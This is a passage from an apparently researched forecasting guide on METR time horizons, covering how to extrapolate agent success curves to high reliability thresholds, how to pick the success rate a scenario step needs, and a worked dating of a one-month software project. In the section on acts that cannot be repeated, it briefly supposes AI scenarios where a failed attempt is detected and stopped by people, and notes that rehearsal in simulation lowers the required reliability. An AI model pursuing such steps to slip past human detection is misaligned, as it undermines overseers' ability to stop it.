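The rule for the calendar offset works for any success threshold, but METR's results page gives horizons only at 50 and 80 percent. To date a step that needs a higher success rate, a forecaster has to extend the fitted curve past the published points. The curves that fit METR's data give similar dates at 90 percent. At 99 percent the dates are most of a year apart, and at 99.9 percent there may be no date.

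### Why METR reports no 99 percent horizon

An agent's 99 percent horizon is a small fraction of its 50 percent horizon, so measuring it takes many very short tasks. METR explains on its results page that it is hard to design such tasks and to time people on them reliably. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks in the suite.

In the January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, Kwa estimated that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would pass 300 unrelated tasks in a row only 5 percent of the time, so showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent's rate is above 99 percent takes about 300 tasks without a failure. The January suite has 228 tasks spread over nearly 17 doublings of human time, or about 13 per doubling. At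 300 per doubling, it would need about 5,000. The tasks also have to be diverse, because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task on which the agent fails.

Faulty tasks distort 99 percent horizons more than 50 percent horizons. Suppose a faulty scoring program makes 2 percent of the tasks impossible to pass. No agent could then score above 98 percent at any length, and METR would estimate every agent's 99 percent horizon as zero. The 50 percent horizons would hardly change. Kwa therefore wanted the share of faulty tasks to be far below 1 percent. In a band of 300 tasks, 1 percent is three tasks, as many as a 99 percent reliable agent would fail through its own mistakes.

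### The logistic curve and the half-life

Without those measurements, a 99 percent horizon depends on the curve the forecaster assumes. METR's logistic curve is one choice. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, and a single failure ruins the attempt. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, so an agent's 50 percent horizon is its half-life.

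An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks. A two-hour task amounts to two one-hour stretches in a row, so the agent completes a quarter of those. In general, for a 50 percent horizon of h and a human time of t,

success rate = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

Setting the success rate to p and solving for t gives the horizon at that threshold, h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5. The ratio between the 50 percent horizon and the horizon at p is therefore

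horizon ratio = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

For 80 percent, this ratio is 0.693 ÷ 0.223, or 3.1. As a check, an agent that completes one stretch of work 80 percent of the time completes three such stretches in a row 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The table compares this model with a logistic curve that has a slope of 0.6. The months assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success threshold | Logistic: ratio | Doublings | Months after the 50% date | Constant hazard: ratio | Doublings | Months after the 50% date |
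|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 8 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 90% | 13 | 3.7 | 13 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 30 | 4.9 | 18 | 14 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 99% | 200 | 7.7 | 28 | 69 | 6.1 | 22 |

On short tasks, the failure rate in Ord's model is almost proportional to task length. Cutting failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore requires tasks a tenth as long, a difference of 3.3 doublings. Ord calculated that each further nine of reliability would take about two more years at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about one year. On the logistic curve, each further nine requires tasks about 14 times shorter and takes nearly 14 months at the faster rate.

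### How well the curves fit

Ord drew the half-life curve over METR's published results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. It uses one parameter instead of the logistic's two. Ord offered this as a suggestion and asked for a formal test.

The half-life model already has trouble at 80 percent, where it predicts a ratio of 3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise, but the best estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are between 4.4 and 6.0. Gus Hamilton then tested the model with a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k, to let the hazard change with task length:

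success rate = (1/2)^((t ÷ h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail in each later minute. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord reported that Hamilton had found k significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. For people, k was even lower, about 0.37. Ord had noticed signs of a falling hazard among METR's human testers in 2025. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20 percent.

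A lower k makes an agent better on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter ones, so it raises the ratio at every threshold above 50 percent. The Weibull ratio is the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/k. With k at 0.6, the ratios are 6.6 at 80 percent, 23 at 90, 77 at 95 and about 1,160 at 99. The 99 percent ratio is nearly six times the logistic one, which puts the 99 percent date nine months later than the logistic date. Ord gives a larger gap based on Hamilton's fits, with the Weibull 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic one.

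METR's data can't show which curve is right. Ord reports that the logistic fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, but slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, and calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". The logistic and Weibull also scored about equally in Barry's tests on left-out results. To tell the curves apart, METR would need results from tasks about 1/200 as long as an agent's 50 percent horizon. The constant-hazard model predicts 99.7 percent success on those tasks, the logistic 99.0 and the Weibull 97.2. In 300 such tasks, the expected number of failures would be about one under constant hazard, three under the logistic, and eight or nine under the Weibull. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the tasks would take a person three or four minutes, and METR's suite has few tasks of that length.

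The table below shows how far the readings spread for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50 and 80 percent horizons follow from Barry's note for METR. The last two columns extend the same curves to 99 percent, before and after Barry's correction for errors in human times.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 s | 1 min 10 s |
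| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 s | 40 s |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 min | 2 min |

The 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of 1.4. The uncorrected 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings, which is more than 14 months of progress. The correction narrows the 99 percent gap to a factor of three.

### Falling hazard or mixed tasks

A falling hazard could mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task. It could also arise if the hazard were constant within each task but higher for harder tasks. Ord raised the second possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from many different tasks can't distinguish between the two explanations.

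Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Across all tasks, the agent's 50 percent horizon is 45 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is 10 minutes. The ratio between them is 4.5, close to the measured values. No single task has a falling hazard, but the hazard seems to fall with length because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, and nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

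The explanation matters at 99 percent. In this example, the agent's true 99 percent horizon is 25 seconds, and its 50 percent horizon is 110 times as long. A logistic curve through the same 50 and 80 percent horizons gives a ratio of about 150, and a Weibull curve gives about 280. Someone who knew the 50 and 80 percent horizons exactly could still misestimate the 99 percent horizon by a factor of 2.5.

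Running the same task repeatedly can separate the two explanations, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Repeated runs of GPT-5 showed large differences between tasks of the same length, so mixing probably accounts for at least part of the fall in hazard.

Two studies of long agent runs found that the hazard rises during a run instead of falling. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested agents on business decisions, found that performance can collapse within 16 steps when the agent directs itself. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster than in proportion to task length, and attributed this to errors correlated across steps. But correlation alone would normally make reliability fall more slowly. If each of ten steps has a 5 percent chance of failure, an agent completes all ten 60 percent of the time when failures are independent, but 95 percent of the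 time when they always occur together. For reliability to fall faster, the chance of a first error must grow as the run continues, for example because the agent loses track of earlier information.

These findings don't contradict Hamilton's, because a hazard that rises within each task can still appear to fall when easy and hard tasks are pooled. They matter to a forecaster who has measured an agent on one kind of work. If the hazard on that work rises as in a Weibull curve with k = 1.5, the 50 percent horizon is only about 17 times the 99 percent horizon. A forecaster who knows only the step's length needs the curve for all tasks together, whatever causes its shape.

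### The reliability ceiling

All three curves approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter, but real agents may not. Barry tried a 99.5 percent ceiling, under which an agent fails at least one task in 200, however short the tasks are. The figure comes from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Barry said the exact choice was not carefully considered.

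With a slope of 0.6, this ceiling hardly affects the lower thresholds. The ratio stays at 5 at 80 percent and rises from 30 to just over 33 at 95 percent. At 99 percent it more than doubles, from 200 to about 445, because the ceiling accounts for half of the failures that the threshold allows. At 99.9 percent there is no horizon, since even a one-second task has a success rate of only 99.5 percent. If the agent fails one trivial task in 100 rather than one in 200, there is no 99 percent horizon either.

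An agent's 50 percent horizon could grow from a working week to a working year while the agent still fails one trivial task in 200. The date for 99.9 percent therefore depends on when that failure rate falls to one in 1,000. METR's trend line contains no information about when that will happen, because the standard fit assumes that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter.

A forecaster also has to know what causes the ceiling. If the failures come from broken tasks, they limit only the scores in METR's suite, and the agent might do better in the scenario. If the agent misreads an instruction once in 200 attempts, it will probably do so in the scenario too. Reading the failed runs on easy tasks is the most direct way to find out.

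### Whether higher thresholds follow the same trend

METR expects true horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are so alike. Their doubling times in the 2025 paper were 212 and 213 days.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kwa noted, the two horizons are not fully independent. If the slope were shared, their doubling times would be identical by construction.

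Hamilton's fits give better support for drawing the 99 percent line parallel to the 50 percent line. According to Ord, k changed little as models improved over the years, while the overall hazard fell, and the two lines are parallel if k stays constant. But those fits also extrapolate from the middle of the data, where a change in rare failures on easy tasks would be hard to see.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives some reason to doubt that rare failures are disappearing as quickly. It evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. More accurate models still gave different results from run to run and still failed on reworded prompts. These measures differ from success on easy tasks, so they don't refute METR's expectation. But an agent that can fail because a prompt is reworded will fail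 some tasks well within its ability, which puts a ceiling on its success rate.

METR's expectation is reasonable for thresholds well below any ceiling on the success rate, but even there it gives only the doubling time. To date the step from one threshold to the next, a forecaster also needs the distance between their trend lines, which depends on the curve relating success rate to task length.

### How far to extend the curve

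The most direct tests of the horizons stop not far above 80 percent. Nguyen and Fithian averaged their score for the 80 percent horizon over thresholds from 75 to 85 percent and scored none higher. Past that point, a forecaster can use the measured ratio at 80 percent to limit the choice of curves. The following ranges cover logistic and Weibull curves whose ratio at 80 percent is between 4 and 6, again with a doubling time of 3.6 months:

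| Success threshold | Months after the 50% date |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7 to 9 |
| 90% | 11 to 15 |
| 95% | 15 to 21 |
| 99% | 24 to 35, or never if there is a ceiling at or below 99% |

With the January 2026 suite's doubling time of 131 days, every figure is about a fifth longer.

A forecaster can read a 90 percent date off the curve almost as reliably as an 80 percent date, by adding about 13 months to the 50 percent date. At 95 percent, the uncertainty is about one doubling time in either direction, so the forecast should give a range instead of a single date. Above 95 percent, the curve gives only an earliest date, which for 99 percent is about two years after the 50 percent date. A more precise estimate requires testing agents on several hundred varied tasks that resemble the step being forecast.

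## Choosing the success rate a scenario step requires

The success rate a step requires depends on how the step fits into its scenario. Suppose a forecaster wants the date when a scenario reaches a 50 percent chance of success. If ten steps in a row must all succeed, an AI system needs a 93 percent success rate on each. If the scenario has one step and the system gets ten independent tries, 7 percent is enough, as long as someone can tell which try worked. With a slope of 0.6, the trend reaches 7 percent on a given task about 4.4 doublings before it reaches 50 percent, and 93 percent about 4.4 doublings after. At 3.6 months per doubling, those two dates are more than two and a half years apart.

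To find the threshold for a particular step, a forecaster can answer five questions in order:

1. How likely must the whole scenario be to succeed?
2. How many steps must all succeed?
3. Can anyone notice that a step has failed and try it again?
4. Does one failure end the attempt?
5. Can many copies of the system try at once?

### How likely the whole scenario must be

The success rate to require depends on what the date is for. Someone who wants a best guess at when a scenario becomes feasible can use 50 percent. Someone preparing for a dangerous scenario needs to know when it becomes a real possibility, which might mean 10 percent. A company that plans to depend on an AI system might want 90 percent. If the scenario has a single step and allows a single try, the chosen percentage is also the success threshold for that step. In that case, the 10 percent date falls 3.7 doublings before the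 50 percent date, and the 90 percent date falls 3.7 doublings after it.

### Steps that must all succeed

If a system's success rate on each of k steps is p, and failures are independent,

chance that all k steps succeed = p^k

For even odds over ten steps, p^10 has to equal 0.5, so p is the tenth root of 0.5, or 93 percent. The table gives the success rate each step needs:

| Steps that must all succeed | 50% overall | 80% overall | 90% overall |
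|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| 5 | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

These figures suit steps of similar length. If one step is much longer than the rest, it accounts for most of the risk of failure. For example, a scenario might have nine one-hour steps and one one-month step (167 hours). With a slope of 0.6, a system that completes the one-month step 55 percent of the time completes each one-hour step 99 percent of the time, and all ten about half the time. The forecaster can then date the long step using a 55 percent success rate instead of 93 percent. This assumes that the fitted curve is right about short tasks, and a system that misreads one simple instruction in 50 would do worse than the curve predicts.

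The formula is for steps that would count as separate tasks in METR's suite. Applying it to the stages of a single task counts the same risk twice, because METR's results on long tasks already include the chance of a slip at each stage. For example, under the formula, a system with 93 percent success on one-day tasks has even odds of completing ten one-day steps. If the ten days form a single project, METR's curve applies to the whole length, and the same system completes 65 percent of ten-day tasks.

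Steps of the same kind often fail for the same reason, so a system that completes the first few is more likely to complete the rest. Its chance of completing all ten is therefore higher than p^10, and the rates in the table are somewhat too strict for such steps.

### Steps that can be tried again

If a system gets n independent tries at a step,

chance that at least one try succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

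The success rate each try needs falls quickly as n grows:

| Independent tries | 50% overall | 80% overall | 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 21% | 42% | 54% |
| 10 | 7% | 15% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Retries help only if someone can tell success from failure. Suppose a system succeeds on 7 percent of tries, gets ten tries, and its user accepts the first result that passes a test. With a perfect test, the chance of ending up with a good result is about 50 percent. That chance falls to 41 percent if the test passes 5 percent of bad results, and to 25 percent if it passes 20 percent of them, because a bad result often passes before a good one appears. With no test, the user has no basis for choosing among the results, so ten tries give the same chance as one.

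The success rate required at each step of a chain depends on where the checks come. If a reliable check follows each of ten steps and the system gets three tries at each, it needs a 59 percent success rate per step for even odds of completing the chain. If the only check comes at the end and the system can run the whole chain ten times, it needs 76 percent. Checking after every step lowers the required rate even though it allows at most 30 step attempts in total, compared with 100.

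One failure ends the attempt if it uses up something irreplaceable or alerts people who then prevent another try. In either case n is 1, however good the check is.

Running many copies at once raises n without taking more calendar time, so the computing budget becomes the limit. Copies count as retries only if a failed copy doesn't spoil the attempt for the others and someone can pick out the one that succeeded.

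### When failures repeat

The retry formula holds only if tries are independent, but a system that fails a task tends to fail it again. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon. If it has a 50 percent chance of success on each try at those tasks, ten tries raise its chance of at least one success on a random task of that length from 50 percent to 67 percent, compared with 99.9 percent if the tries were independent.

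The single-try threshold is higher when a system fails some tasks on every try. Suppose a system always succeeds on a sixth of tasks, gives mixed results on a third and always fails on the other half. Its success rate on a random task is 33 percent with one try and 50 percent with ten. The trend reaches 33 percent only 1.2 doublings before it reaches 50 percent, compared with 4.4 doublings for the 7 percent in the formula. A hundred copies would do hardly better than ten, because the system never completes the half of tasks it always fails.

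Switching to another model helps less than it would if models failed independently. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between different models' success rates across tasks. Much of this is because all models do worse on longer tasks, but a correlation of 0.40 remained after they adjusted for task length. Without repeated runs of the system being forecast, a forecaster should require a success rate of about 33 percent for a step that allows many checkable tries, and treat 7 percent as the lower limit.

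### Research automation with checkable results

Suppose an AI company wants agents to make its training code run faster. A program measures the speed and confirms that the output hasn't changed, a failed run wastes only computing time, and the company can run hundreds of copies of the agent. The required success rate is then low, and it depends mostly on the cost of each run. An agent that succeeds in a tenth of its runs needs ten runs per success on average, so it costs as much as a person if each run costs a tenth of what the person would be paid for the task.

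*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timing analysis behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that agents were perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on METR's tasks on average. That puts the break-even success rate at 10 to 20 percent, before the cost of checking. A company with a long list of such tasks can give people the ones its agents never solve. If the scenario depends on one particular task, repeated failures raise the threshold to about 33 percent.

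The threshold may also matter more for this kind of work than for METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 percent horizon of only hours or days. If the two horizons are a working year and two working days, they are seven doublings apart. That is nearly twice the gap that a slope of 0.6 gives, so switching from the 50 to the 90 percent threshold would move the date nearly twice as far.

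A low threshold is wrong for a scenario in which AI does all of the research. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, each remaining failure is likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### One long project without outside checking

Suppose a system spends the equivalent of three months building something from a vague description, and nobody can judge the result until much later. Running extra copies doesn't help, because nobody can pick out the best result. The system can check its own work, but METR's success rates already include any gain from this. The threshold is therefore the success rate the scenario needs from this step. For even odds overall, that is 50 percent if nothing else can fail, or 79 percent per project if three such projects must all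 succeed.

The trend may also be too optimistic for this step, because agents rely heavily on feedback. Forecasters from FutureSearch, who contributed to *Timelines Forecast*, noted that agents on the RE-Bench research problems called the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts called it 3.4 times. Lifland, Jurkovic and the FutureSearch forecasters estimated how many more months AI would need, at the 2024 rate of progress, before it could do month-long projects at 80 percent reliability without tests or detailed instructions. Jurkovic's median was three months, Lifland's was six and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 18. Lifland's 80 percent confidence interval ran from under one month to 45 months.

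Jurkovic drew partly on METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks. The best success rate on messy tasks lagged the best rate on tidy ones by about seven months for tasks longer than an hour, and by 15 months for shorter tasks. These delays are comparable to the time models take to go from 50 to 80 percent success, and a forecaster should add them separately instead of raising the threshold to cover them. Adding a few months is not enough for work such as designing AI evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' attempts useful, as Newsroom America reported.

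### An act that cannot be repeated

Some steps allow only one try. A failed spacecraft landing destroys the spacecraft, and in some AI scenarios people who notice a failed attempt prevent another. The formula for retries doesn't apply to these steps. The threshold is instead the chance of success the scenario needs, or higher if other steps must also succeed.

If someone chooses when to act, the date also depends on how much they stand to lose. Trying is worthwhile on average when

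success rate > loss from failure ÷ (loss from failure + gain from success)

If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the threshold is 50 percent. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80 percent, and if it is 49 times the gain, 98 percent. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the ratio of loss to gain delays the date by the time the horizon takes to double 1.2 times. METR's January note puts the success rate that makes automation worthwhile at 98 percent or more for tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. At such a high rate, the fitted curve gives only an earliest possible date.

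A reckless actor may try long before this point. If ten groups each make one attempt with a 7 percent chance of success, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent. A forecaster should therefore consider how many groups could act, as well as how careful a typical one would be. Rehearsal can also lower the threshold for part of the work. If the system can practice a stage in a realistic simulation, it can try many times and check the results, so only the final performance needs the higher success rate.

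### Thresholds in published forecasts

Kwa and colleagues used a 50 percent success rate to forecast that AI would reach one-month tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. They followed item response theory, which defines a test taker's ability as the difficulty at which the chance of success is even. They calculated 80 percent horizons only to see whether the choice of threshold changed the trend. If people can check the results, a 50 percent threshold suits their forecast that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks, but a company can't use it to decide when to stop checking.

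*AI 2027* used an 80 percent success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. They thought that a system with skills as evenly spread as human researchers' skills would need a success rate somewhat below 50 percent. One of their reasons was that METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded, which makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical person.

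Current AI systems have very uneven skills. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a system that succeeds on 40 percent of tasks at human speed and cost would succeed on only 45 to 50 percent if it had ten times as long, which might call for a threshold above 90 percent. They expected the first superhuman coders to have more even skills, so they chose 80 percent, which also let them use METR's published horizons.

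The forecasters left their uncertainty about the threshold out of the model, since any change in reliability can be expressed as a change in task length. With a slope of 0.6, raising the required success rate from 80 to 90 percent is equivalent to making the task 2.6 times as long. That difference is small compared with their uncertainty about the length itself. Lifland's 80 percent range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's suite ran from one month to 1,200 years, or nearly 14 doublings.

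The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the new model forecast the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model again used only 80 percent horizons, so Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50 percent result did not affect it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was unsure whether the milestone required an 80 percent horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of ten doublings. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The cut was 1.6 doublings, about two thirds of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

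By August the group was giving horizons much less weight in its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the calculation uses no success threshold. The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies mainly on METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. It predicts that a system able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027.

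METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has no success threshold either. The 99 percent in the title is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate. Kwa left out time horizons because the AI Futures Model's dates depended heavily on whether time-horizon growth would accelerate, and because Kwa considered time horizons too poorly defined to settle that question.

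The choice of end point still matters in Kwa's model. The automated share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At the growth rates the model assumes for January 2026, the share would take 1.4 to 3.9 years to rise from 90 to 99 percent, depending on how quickly greater capability turns into automation. Acceleration from automation itself would shorten this time.

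### Human reliability as the threshold

People fail long tasks too, so some forecasters would ask when AI becomes as reliable as people instead of when it reaches a fixed success rate. On HCAST, METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts, or 62 percent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, compares METR's logistic curve for these people with the curves for AI systems. The human curve has a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38, which implies success rates of 22 percent on 16-hour tasks and 7 percent on 167-hour tasks.

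The post's human-relative horizon is the length at which an AI system's curve crosses the human one. Writing a for the system's slope and b for the human slope,

log₂ (crossing length) = (a × log₂ (AI's 50% horizon) − b × log₂ (people's 50% horizon)) ÷ (a − b)

GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes is longer than people's, and its success rate equals theirs on tasks of about 4.5 hours. That task length doubled every 1.9 months, far faster than the 50 percent horizon, so the post projected that AI would match human reliability on one-month tasks in December 2026 but reach 50 percent success on them in November 2030.

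The formula divides by the difference between two slopes, so it becomes unstable when they are close. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a slope of 0.58, had a crossing length of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40, had one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people had succeeded on 50 percent of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the crossing length for Opus 4.5 would have been 36 minutes. The post warns against reading much into the 444 billion figure, but argues that it shows Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's contractors.

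A commenter suspected that the flat curve came from surprising failures on short tasks, which is what Barry later found for Claude Opus 4.6. With the shared slope of 0.58, Opus 4.6 matches people's success rate at a task length of about 180 hours. That is still a working month, but both the model and the people would fail more than nine in ten tasks that long. A forecaster therefore learns almost nothing from that match about a step that has to succeed.

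The human data are also doubtful, because METR's contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. A contractor who gives up after an afternoon is a poor guide to how an employee who has to finish the job would do. To allow for this, the post also tests stronger human curves. With METR's data, AI would overtake people at every task length in September 2026. If people succeeded on 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, the date would be December 2026, and at 80 percent, April 2027. These dates span only seven months, but they come from a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the statistical support for that curve depended on which models the fit included.

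The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* questions whether human ability depends on task length at all. For example, it isn't true that anyone can write a short book but only a genius can write a long one. The LessWrong post replies that METR's longer tasks may also be harder, and that people's reliability on long but simple work is a poor guide to how they do on those tasks. Both points can be true, in which case the human threshold depends on what makes the step long. A competent person's success rate stays high over a long series of routine jobs, and AI has to match it, but that person's rate may be well under 50 percent for a month of work on a difficult bug.

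When a scenario depends on a choice between AI and people, the natural threshold is the success rate people achieve. An automated coder is an example, because the AI Futures Project defines it by whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. The human success rate is irrelevant when a step simply has to work.

### The case for 50 percent and the case for 80

The main argument for a 50 percent threshold is that METR measures the 50 percent horizon best, since the choice of curve and a few broken tasks change it less than they change horizons at higher thresholds. A 50 percent success rate is also close to human performance against a deadline. A task's length is the typical time taken by the people who completed it, so someone given exactly that long would finish in about half of attempts, or somewhat less often.

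The argument for requiring a success rate of 80 percent or more is that it is closer to what people need before they depend on a system. METR says a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Someone who delegates tasks at a 50 percent success rate has to check every result and redo half of them, and for many tasks checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

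But an 80 percent success rate on METR's suite does not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated for the same models from other benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those gaps are five doublings or more, over twice the distance between the 50 and 80 percent thresholds. To cover them by raising the threshold, a forecaster would have to set it at about 95 percent, where the curve is already unreliable. It is better to correct for the kind of work separately and use the threshold only for the chance of success the step needs.

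A forecaster can extend the 50 percent trend for every step, then add the calendar offset to the resulting date if the step requires a higher success rate, or subtract it if the step requires a lower one.

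## Dating one scenario step from start to finish

Suppose a scenario requires an AI agent to complete a software project that takes a skilled person one working month, or 167 hours. The project is self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result, so it resembles the tasks METR measures. Starting from METR's November 2026 results, the trend reaches 50 percent success on this project in July 2027, 80 percent in March 2028 and 95 percent around the end of 2028. For ordinary research work inside an AI company, the dates are probably one to two years later.

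### Choosing the starting horizon

The newest horizon estimate, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, is about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 hours at a 50 percent success rate if the update used that threshold. The figure is rounded, and Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the new task suite are estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

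Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough check. In May 2026 METR put its 50 percent horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This would be a weak starting point, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, which makes the figure closer to a lower limit than an estimate. The interval also spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress. Still, the two readings are consistent, since a 16-hour horizon in early May that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours around the end of September.

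The count below starts on 20 November 2026, the day METR published the update. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, so GPT-6 Astra must have come out earlier, and every date in the count is at least a week or two late.

### The dates at three thresholds

To go from 40 hours to 167, the horizon must double log₂(167 ÷ 40), or 2.06, times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.4 months, which gives the 50 percent date.

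The 80 percent date is 8.4 months after the 50 percent date, because a ratio of 5 corresponds to that delay. On the logistic curve with the same slope, the ratio for 95 percent is about 30, so the 95 percent date is 17.8 months after the 50 percent date.

| Success threshold | 50% horizon the agent needs | Doublings from 40 hours | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours | 2.1 | 7.4 | July 2027 |
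| 80% | 835 hours | 4.4 | 15.8 | March 2028 |
| 95% | about 5,100 hours | 7.0 | 25.2 | December 2028 |

To be 80 percent reliable on a one-month project, an agent needs a 50 percent horizon of five working months. To be 95 percent reliable, it needs a 50 percent horizon of about two and a half working years. At 95 percent, the date also starts to depend on the choice of curve, ranging from October 2028 to April 2029 across the logistic and Weibull curves that fit the 80 percent data.

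The same curve implies that GPT-6 Astra would succeed on about 23 percent of one-month projects today. The step may already be close to feasible if the scenario allows several tries and someone can recognize a good result.

All of this assumes that the project is one indivisible task, and Cotra doubts that many month-long projects are. Debugging a single failing test is hard to divide among people, but a team can split up a month of work, and most projects of many person-months may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

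How much splitting the project helps depends on whether each piece can be tested and retried. Suppose it divides cleanly into four pieces of about 42 hours. If all four must work the first time, an agent needs 84 percent success on each for a 50 percent chance of completing the project. The trend reaches that level in late September 2027, later than the July date for the undivided project. If a reliable test follows each piece and the agent gets three independent tries at it, 46 percent success per try is enough, and GPT-6 Astra is already slightly above that. Cotra expects splitting to help somewhat less in practice, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

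### Which input moves the date most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The entries are in months.

| Changed input | 50% date | 80% date | 95% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 6.4 months instead of 3.6 | 5.9 later | 12.4 later | 19.9 later |
| Doubling time of 1.9 months instead of 3.6 | 3.5 earlier | 7.5 earlier | 11.9 earlier |
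| Starting horizon of 16 hours instead of 40 | 4.8 later | 4.8 later | 4.8 later |
| Starting horizon of 100 hours instead of 40 | 4.8 earlier | 4.8 earlier | 4.8 earlier |
| Ratio of 10 instead of 5 | no change | 3.6 later | 7.6 later |

The slow doubling time is 196 days, METR's long-run figure for models since 2019. The fast one is about 1.9 months, which is the 3.6-month doubling time divided by 1.9. That divisor comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 3.6-month figure probably includes some of that acceleration already, so 1.9 months is a deliberately fast assumption.

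The starting horizon of 16 hours is the Mythos Preview figure. The 100-hour figure comes from Cotra, who guessed in March that agents would pass that length by the end of 2026 on software tasks like those in METR's suite.

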